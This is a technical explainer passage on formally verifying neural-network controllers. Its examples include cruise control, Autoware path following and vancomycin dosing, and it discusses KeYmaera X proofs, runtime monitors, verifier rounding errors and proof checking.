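The model is more realistic than the cruise-control example. The other car can change its acceleration at any moment, while the controlled car may take up to T seconds to react. As before, B_min is the weakest braking of the controlled car and B_max the strongest braking of the other car. Neither car can reverse or exceed a maximum speed V. When a car reaches one of these limits, the model sets its acceleration to zero, and the controlled car detects this change only at its next decision.

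The envelope for driving behind has three cases:

- If the car brakes at B_min or more, it must be able to stop behind the other car's stopping point with brakes of only B_min, even if it is braking harder now.
- If it brakes more gently but will still stop within T seconds, the condition uses the actual braking force.
- Otherwise, it must still be able to stop in time if it starts braking T seconds later.

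If no case applies, the car must brake with at least B_min.

In the earlier example, both cars drive at 30 m/s, B_min is 5 m/s² and B_max is 10 m/s². With a reaction time of one second, braking immediately requires an initial gap of 45 metres. Holding the speed for a second before braking uses another 30 metres, so it requires a gap of more than 75. Accelerating at 5 m/s² for that second requires more than 110, because the car travels 32.5 metres and then needs 122.5 to stop from 35 m/s, while the car ahead travels at least 45 metres before stopping. A driver who keeps a two-second gap is 60 metres behind, where this envelope permits only braking, so a monitor based on it would interrupt such a driver constantly.

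For driving ahead of another car, Prebet and colleagues describe the road as seen by an observer moving at the maximum speed V. To this observer, both cars drift backwards, and a car that accelerates to V comes to a stop. The danger is now that the car behind accelerates as hard as it can, and the controlled car avoids a collision by accelerating too. Suppose V is 40 m/s, and the controlled car drives at 30 m/s and can be relied on to accelerate at 4 m/s². The car behind drives at 35 m/s and can accelerate at 5 m/s². Relative to the observer, the controlled car falls back 12.5 metres before it reaches V and the other car falls back 2.5 metres, so the gap between them must initially exceed 10 metres.

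KeYmaera X proved for both positions that the cars never collide, however long the trip lasts, if the initial gap satisfies the condition for that position. Each theorem covers only one other car. The two theorems don't simply combine, because with one car close in front and another close behind, the fallback for the front car requires braking while the fallback for the rear car requires acceleration.

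### From the model to three actions

The networks in the case study compute scores for braking, holding speed and accelerating instead of choosing an acceleration, and the car takes the action with the highest score. Prebet and colleagues therefore wrote a second version of the controller with three scores and proved in KeYmaera X that it refines the first, so the proof of collision freedom also applies to it. They derived the monitor from this second version, for the case where the controlled car is the one behind.

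However, the networks supplied with the challenge did not fit this controller. Their actions changed a target speed, and a separate controller adjusted the car's speed to match it. If the car was driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20, "brake" lowered the target to 15, so the car accelerated. In the case study's written specification, braking always slows a moving car. Prebet and colleagues changed the simulator's settings to match the specification and trained a new network with two layers of 256 units.

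They tested this network in 1,000 simulated trips that started inside the invariant. In the default setting, a standard traffic model controls the front car. In the second setting, the front car makes an emergency stop and the controlled car can brake only with B_min. The slides of their talk, by Prebet and colleagues, give the average rewards and crash rates for both:

| Setting | Network alone | Monitor with braking fallback | Shield |
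|---|---|---|---|
| Default, reward | 17.63 | 16.72 | 17.63 |
| Default, crashes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency stop, reward | 5.44 | 16.47 | 16.47 |
| Emergency stop, crashes | 99.6% | 0% | 0% |

In the default setting, the monitor with the fallback reduced the reward by about 5 percent, while the shield did not reduce it. The shielded car held its speed in 6.3 percent of time steps, and the car with the fallback never did.

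In the default results, the network made a thousand trips without a crash, but N³V then checked it for two cars and found 14,917 counterexample regions in 3.6 hours. Simulations based on these regions produced 538 crashes in the default setting, all of which braking could have prevented, and 3,593 when the front car made an emergency stop. The crash-free trips were therefore weak evidence that the network was safe, and they would be equally weak evidence for the shield. The case for the shield rests on the proof, which applies only if the simulator fits the model.

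Prebet and colleagues could not test this fully. In early experiments, the simulator deviated from the dL model so often that a complete model monitor would have switched off the shield in most of the state space. They replaced that monitor with a test of whether the current state satisfies the invariant. They also had to relax the speed limits in this test, because the simulator sometimes produced speeds below zero or above V. The test can't detect brakes that are too weak until the car has left the invariant. The experiment therefore shows that the controller monitor prevents crashes in this simulator, but gives little evidence of how a model monitor would perform.

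### Why the simulator misled the network

The traffic model in the default setting was designed to study congestion, and its cars rarely brake hard, so the network had little chance to learn about emergency stops. The simulator also gave the controlled car full braking power, although the specification guarantees only B_min. The simulator seems to start trips from only a small part of the permitted states.

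Prebet and colleagues trained a second network to address these faults. They placed 80 percent of the starting states inside the invariant and gave cars a 15 percent chance of beginning an emergency stop in each control cycle. To make verification easier, they set both B_min and B_max to 5 m/s² and reduced the network to two layers of 16 units. The network drove 1,000 trips behind a braking car without crashing.

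This network failed the check too. N³V considered traffic with two to five cars and assumed that each car beyond the front car is faster than the one behind it. It found 11,059 counterexample regions in 1.9 hours. Simulations from these regions led to 4,852 crashes in the default setting and 8,713 when the front car braked. Neither network received a safety certificate, and the first was usable only with the monitor or the shield.

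In 181 of the default simulations and 40 of those with a braking front car, the car crashed even when it made an emergency stop immediately, which contradicts the dL proof. The cause was the simulator's use of Euler's method, which moves a car at constant speed for a short step and then updates the speed. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² from 30 m/s stops after 90 metres. With ten steps per second, Euler's method gives 91.5 metres, and with 100 steps it gives 90.15. If a stationary car is 91 metres ahead, the coarse simulation shows a crash, although the exact equations give a stop one metre short of it. Smaller steps eliminated these false crashes but left nearly all the crashes that the network caused.

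Prebet and colleagues conclude that the simulator is not reliable enough for training safe car controllers. They treated their model as correct because it follows the written specification, but they acknowledge that in other projects the model may be wrong, so a mismatch alone doesn't show whether to correct the model or the simulator.

Sensor faults in a real vehicle are another source of mismatch. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) tested a small autonomous racing car with a neural-network controller. Verification correlated strongly with safe driving in situations similar to the modelled environment. They also identified patterns of faults in the laser scanner that measures the car's distance to the walls.

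### Monitoring the Autoware controller

The controller in Ishii's October 2026 Autoware study steers along a circular arc towards a point on the planned path and sets the acceleration from the speed error using PID, a standard feedback formula. Although this controller is not neural, the study is relevant to neural controllers because the monitor uses only recorded states and commands, and because Autoware is a practical driving platform rather than a benchmark.

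The abstract model has a tolerance ε for the position and a permitted range for the speed. Ishii proved in KeYmaera X that the car always stays within ε of an arc to its target point, and that its speed is in the permitted range whenever the car comes within ε of the target. He also proved that the car can reach its target at a permitted speed from every reachable state in which it is moving and the target is ahead.

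He used monitoring rather than a proof to check whether Autoware's code chose only actions that the model permits. He wrote the monitoring script by hand instead of deriving it with ModelPlex, and ran it on recordings of completed trips. For each stretch of driving towards a target point, it tested whether the starting state satisfied the model's initial condition and whether every later state and command satisfied the conditions on curvature, speed and acceleration.

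Ishii ran 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, each in a simple simulator and in AWSIM, which has a physics engine. With tolerances of 0.2 metres and 0.8 m/s, the stretches divide as follows:

| Outcome | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Initial condition not met | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| All conditions met, target reached | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| All conditions met, target missed | 0.0% | 0.0% |
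| A condition violated, target reached | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| A condition violated, target missed | 5.7% | 10.3% |

The zeros in the third row held for every tolerance Ishii tried. This is an empirical result, since the proof only shows that some permitted sequence of accelerations reaches the target, not that all do. Unlike a full model monitor, this monitor also doesn't compare the motion with the differential equations. The car never missed a target when all conditions held, which suggests that any mismatch between its motion and the equations was small in these runs.

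With a tolerance of 0.05 metres, the share of stretches that met all conditions and reached the target fell to 63.9 percent in the simple simulator and 43.7 percent in AWSIM. Increasing the tolerance from 0.2 to 0.8 metres raised the share by only 1.0 and 3.4 percentage points, respectively. Ishii concludes that Autoware follows its path to within about 0.2 to 0.4 metres and 0.8 m/s.

Autoware was supposed to limit its acceleration commands to 1 m/s² in either direction, but some in the logs reached 2.5 m/s². Ishii had set the model's limit at 1.5 m/s² to allow for most outliers, so these commands still violate the model. Seven tasks in the simple simulator and 19 in AWSIM produced no logs because planning or control failed. Ishii excluded these, along with stretches whose recordings ended before the car reached the target, so the percentages cover only the runs that worked well enough to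 analyze. An earlier version of the study had counted 41 AWSIM tasks as failures, presumably because of a fault in how he ran the batch. He repeated them and reached the same conclusions.

The proofs cover following a path but not avoiding other vehicles, which Ishii lists as future work. He considers the monitor fast enough to run during a trip but has not yet used it to override a command.

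## How much of the argument is checked by machine

The safety claim for the cruise-control network depends on several programs and on a theorem that people proved on paper. An error in any of them could make the claim false. A model monitor can't reveal a mistake in the proofs, because it only checks whether the car moves as its model predicts.

### What supports each link

| Link in the argument | What supports it | Independent check |
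|---|---|---|
| Steps of the dL proof | the core of KeYmaera X | other provers confirm the theory behind the core |
| Real arithmetic in the dL proof | Mathematica or Z3 | none |
| Controller monitor | a proof in KeYmaera X | the core, again except for the arithmetic |
| Soundness theorem | a proof on paper | human readers |
| Translation into linear queries | N³V and OVERT | none |
| Search for tiles and combinations | PicoSAT and Z3 | none |
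| Regions where the network may violate the specification | nnenum | none |
| Exact polynomials on each region | Z3 | none |
| Network file | the person who installs it | none |

The dL proof is the best-supported part of the argument. Only the core of KeYmaera X can mark a formula as proved, and *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) gives its size as under 2,000 lines of code. The core contains little more than the axioms and the mechanism for substituting into them. A bug in the tactics that search for proofs can't produce a false theorem, because the core rejects any incorrect step. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Existence and Liveness for Differential Equations* (2020), one automated proof took almost six times as many core steps as the manual version, but it is just as trustworthy.

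Researchers have also proved in Isabelle and in Coq (now called Rocq) that the theory behind the core is sound, as *KeYmaera X Verification* describes. These proofs don't cover every later change to the program. *Implicit Definitions with Differential Equations for KeYmaera X (System Description)* (2022) extends the core slightly and leaves formal verification of the changes to future work.

The core accepts answers about real arithmetic from Mathematica or Z3 without a proof. The older prover KeYmaera 3 could use arithmetic procedures that produce proofs, but they only work for problems with few variables. A person can redo the arithmetic for one cruise-control cycle by hand, but this is rarely practical for larger models.

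On the network side, the soundness theorem assumes a sound verifier for nonlinear queries. If N³V reports a violation, anyone can check it by running the network on the reported state and evaluating the monitor on the result. A "safe" verdict has no comparable check, so it relies more on this assumption. The six "unsafe" results for the aircraft networks are therefore much easier to confirm than the two "safe" ones.

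### How a network verifier can be wrong

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* that all network verifiers are prone to bugs and numerical errors. They consider it nearly infeasible to prove an entire mature verifier correct, because such verifiers are large libraries that run on several platforms.

Rounding can cause errors even in a program without bugs. In exact arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 equals 1, but a computer that evaluates it from left to right in 32-bit floating point gets 0, because that format can't represent 16,777,217. If the computer subtracts first, it gets 1. Suppose a network multiplies this result by 200 and subtracts 100. The output is −100 if the computer adds first, which makes the car brake at full strength, and 100 if it subtracts first, which makes the car accelerate at full strength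 towards the front car.

Szász and colleagues built networks that misled every verifier they tested. They explain that even a verifier that accounts for its own rounding only bounds the network's exact output, and the rounded output of the installed network may lie outside these bounds. They also argue that bounding the rounded output is much harder computationally. For an ordinary controller, fixed-point code with a proved error bound avoids this problem.

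The verifier's rounding can also lead to a false verdict. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) obtained wrong results from the verifier CROWN by changing a network's architecture or weights. This is a danger if a company uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a supplier's network. Jia and Rinard recommend modelling floating-point arithmetic in both the verifier and the deployed network, or using quantised networks.

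Both attacks require someone to manipulate the network. Without an attacker, small errors matter most where a decision is only just permitted, as it is everywhere near the edge of the cruise-control invariant. The exact polynomial check in N³V doesn't protect against all of these errors, because Z3 examines only the regions that nnenum reports. It can remove false alarms, but it can't recover a region that nnenum missed because of a rounding error.

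### Proofs that a second program can check

Researchers can make the verifier output a proof for each result instead of proving the verifier itself correct. A much simpler program, called a proof checker, then checks that proof. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes Marabou as the only proof-producing network verifier known at the time.

The single-unit controller a = max(0, −2v − p) shows what such a proof contains. Suppose the claim is that it brakes at more than 60 whenever p is between 49 and 51 and v is between −61 and −59. The verifier looks for a state with a ≤ 60 and splits the search into two cases. If the unit is active, a counterexample would have to satisfy

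- a + 2v + p = 0
- 60 − a ≥ 0
- −59 − v ≥ 0
- 51 − p ≥ 0

Adding these left-hand sides, with the third counted twice, gives −7, but the sum should be at least zero, so no counterexample exists. If the unit is inactive, then 2v + p ≥ 0, and a similar sum gives −67.

The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. Finding them can take a lot of computation, but a checker only has to add up the multiplied inequalities. Marabou's proof is a tree with one branch for each case and a list of multipliers at the end of each branch.

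Marabou's first checker was written in C++ and could itself make rounding errors. Desmartin and colleagues built a new one in Imandra, an industrial theorem prover with exact real arithmetic. They proved in Imandra that correct multipliers rule out a solution, that the two cases of a ReLU unit cover all possibilities, and that Marabou's eight rules for tightening bounds are valid. They have not yet combined these results into a proof that the whole checker is sound.

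Desmartin and colleagues compared the Imandra checker with Marabou's C++ checker on 90 queries about a robot that navigates without a map. Marabou's checker took about 0.05 seconds per proof on average and the Imandra checker about 106 seconds, roughly 2,000 times as long. They attribute much of the difference to the Imandra checker's data structures, which make it easier to verify but slower to run.

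The new checker starts from the query that Marabou constructed, so it wouldn't catch a mistake in reading the network file. It also wouldn't be enough for the cruise-control network, because N³V uses nnenum instead of Marabou, and a complete certificate would need proofs for the linear bounds, the tiles and Z3's answers as well.

### Joining the two proofs in a theorem prover

Another gap in VerSAILLE is that people combine its two proofs on paper, so no program checks that the formula proved about the network is the one the dL proof needs. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, including Teuber, address this gap in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) with Vehicle, a language for specifying properties of neural networks.

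The Vehicle compiler can turn a specification into a loss function for training the network, queries for Marabou, and a file for a theorem prover. The file declares the network as a function, without its weights, and states the verified property as an axiom or assumption. A person then proves in the theorem prover that the system is safe with any function that has this property. The network is one such function, so the safety of the real system follows inside the prover.

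Their first example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. The wind speed changes by at most 1 per step, and a sensor measures the car's distance from the middle of the road with an error of at most 0.25. The network reads the current measurement x₀ and the previous one x₁ and outputs f, the change in the car's sideways velocity. The property for Marabou is that if both measurements are between −3.25 and 3.25, then

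|f + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25

The proof that this is enough uses the sum of the car's position, its sideways velocity and the wind speed, which is where the car would be one step later if the wind did not change. When we insert the network's property into the equations of motion, everything cancels except the quantity that the network keeps below 1.25, one sensor error, and twice another sensor error. The sum is therefore below 1.25 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 2 in either direction. The wind can add at most 1, so the car is always less than 3 from the middle. The next measurement is then within 3.25, so the property applies again. This induction, like the one for cruise control, covers unlimited time.

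Daggitt and colleagues completed this proof in all four provers that Vehicle supports:

| Prover | How the property enters | Detects a changed network file | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agda | lemma that calls Vehicle | yes | represents real numbers as rationals |
| Rocq | axiom | yes | none reported for these examples |
| Isabelle/HOL | assumption of a local theory | no | tensor types don't fix the shape |
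| Imandra | axiom | no | no standard library for exponentials or derivatives |

Vehicle detects changes to the verified network file by storing its hash, a short code that changes if the file does. In Isabelle and Imandra, someone could retrain the network and keep using the old property without a warning from the prover.

VerSAILLE needs the nondeterministic mirror because its final claim is a dL formula about a hybrid program. Vehicle doesn't need one because the provers it works with can reason about an unspecified function, but those provers lack KeYmaera X's specialised automation for hybrid systems. The two approaches could be combined, since researchers have already implemented dL in Isabelle, Rocq and PVS.

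The theorem prover still accepts the results of Marabou and the Vehicle compiler without checking them. The compiler code that exports specifications is less than 1,000 lines for each prover, but Vehicle's connections to training and verification tools add another 60,000 lines of Haskell. Daggitt and colleagues consider the risk of a mistranslation low because the language is small. They wanted to avoid moving the network itself into a prover. Earlier attempts scaled poorly and supported only three kinds of operation, while the machine-learning library PyTorch has 3,500.

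In the future, a proof from the network verifier could replace the assumption. A user could then insert the actual network and its proof into the local theory, and Isabelle would check the complete argument.

### The vancomycin proof in detail

The larger case study is the vancomycin-dosing network described in the first section, which has five inputs and two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. The Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long. Daggitt and colleagues believe it is the first proof in a general-purpose prover that a continuous system with a neural controller is safe for unlimited time.

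The published files also show how two machine-checked parts can fail to match. The theorem requires that the current concentration plus the peak from the new dose is at most 30, the safe ceiling in this example. To prove "at most", a verifier must search for values strictly above 30, but Marabou has limited support for strict inequalities, so Daggitt and colleagues adapted the specification. The specification in the exported Rocq file is that the total is below 30 if the current concentration is at most 29.7, and that the dose is below 0.001 if the concentration is between 29.7 and 30.

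At a concentration of exactly 30, these axioms still allow a tiny dose, which could raise the concentration by about 0.00004. The amount is medically irrelevant, but the theorem's condition doesn't permit it, so the printed axioms alone don't imply the condition. Daggitt and colleagues note that the original properties are sufficient for the theorem, but this doesn't show that the adapted ones are. The proof needs either a small tolerance or an additional argument.

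The printed verification command also sets the drug's absorption rate to 3.5 and its elimination rate to 4.5, while the exported file has these values the other way round. A network that passed verification with the command's values could give a dose that raises the concentration to 38.6 under the file's values. The command is probably a misprint, since the other constants in the file fit only the file's values. Vehicle stores the parameters with the verification result, which helps prevent such mistakes.

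### Whether Vehicle can handle the cruise-control specification

A Vehicle specification can nest "and", "not", "if" and implications freely, and Daggitt and colleagues state that it can also contain nonlinear expressions. The language therefore no longer has the restriction that Teuber and colleagues described in 2024, when they wrote that Vehicle could import only linear properties in a standard form, which limited its use for realistic physical systems.

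However, a user still can't verify the cruise-control specification through Vehicle. The limitation was previously in the language and is now in the available solvers. Vehicle requires version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB format, which the existing solvers for nonlinear properties, including N³V, don't yet support. For the same reason, Daggitt and colleagues did not port the ARCH-COMP benchmarks that need nonlinear specifications.

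### Questions to ask about a claimed proof

The words "proved safe for unlimited time" apply to both the car and the dosing device, but the claims differ in what they cover and which tools they trust:

| Question | Cruise control | Vancomycin |
|---|---|---|
| Which model? | front car at constant speed, exact braking at 100 | body as a single volume of blood |
| Which ranges? | distances up to 100, with a fallback at very short distances | concentrations from 0 to 30, ages 18 to 89, weights 50 to 100, and limits on two other inputs |
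| Which cycle time? | at most 0.1 seconds | fixed intervals of 2 time units, no shorter than the time to a dose's peak |
| Which arithmetic? | exact real numbers, or errors up to a proved bound | exact real numbers |
| Which tools does it trust? | KeYmaera X, its arithmetic solver, N³V and its components | Rocq, Vehicle and Marabou |
| Who joined the proofs? | people, on paper | people, in Rocq |

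The paper alone doesn't show exactly what KeYmaera X proved about cruise control, because the printed model has a sign error and a slightly false safety claim. Answering the question about the model therefore means reading the file that the prover checked. Definitions can also contain hidden assumptions. In the vancomycin proof, the printed formula for the total concentration adds up only the doses from the device, so it omits any drug already in the patient's blood, even though that drug affects the first dose. With the example's parameters, less than 0.1 percent of that drug remains by the next dose, but the omission could be dangerous for a drug that leaves the body slowly.

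Readers should ask what happens when the system leaves the ranges, and whether the claim includes a fallback controller. The cycle time has to include the delay before the actuators respond, unless the model accounts for that delay separately. The question about arithmetic applies to both the network on the device and the verifier's calculations, since a tool can reason about exact numbers and still make rounding errors.

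Finally, the list of trusted tools should show whether any program appears more than once. KeYmaera X can use Z3 for the arithmetic in the dL proof, and N³V uses Z3 to check the network. A bug in Z3 could then affect both halves of the argument. Using Mathematica for the dL proof would avoid this overlap.
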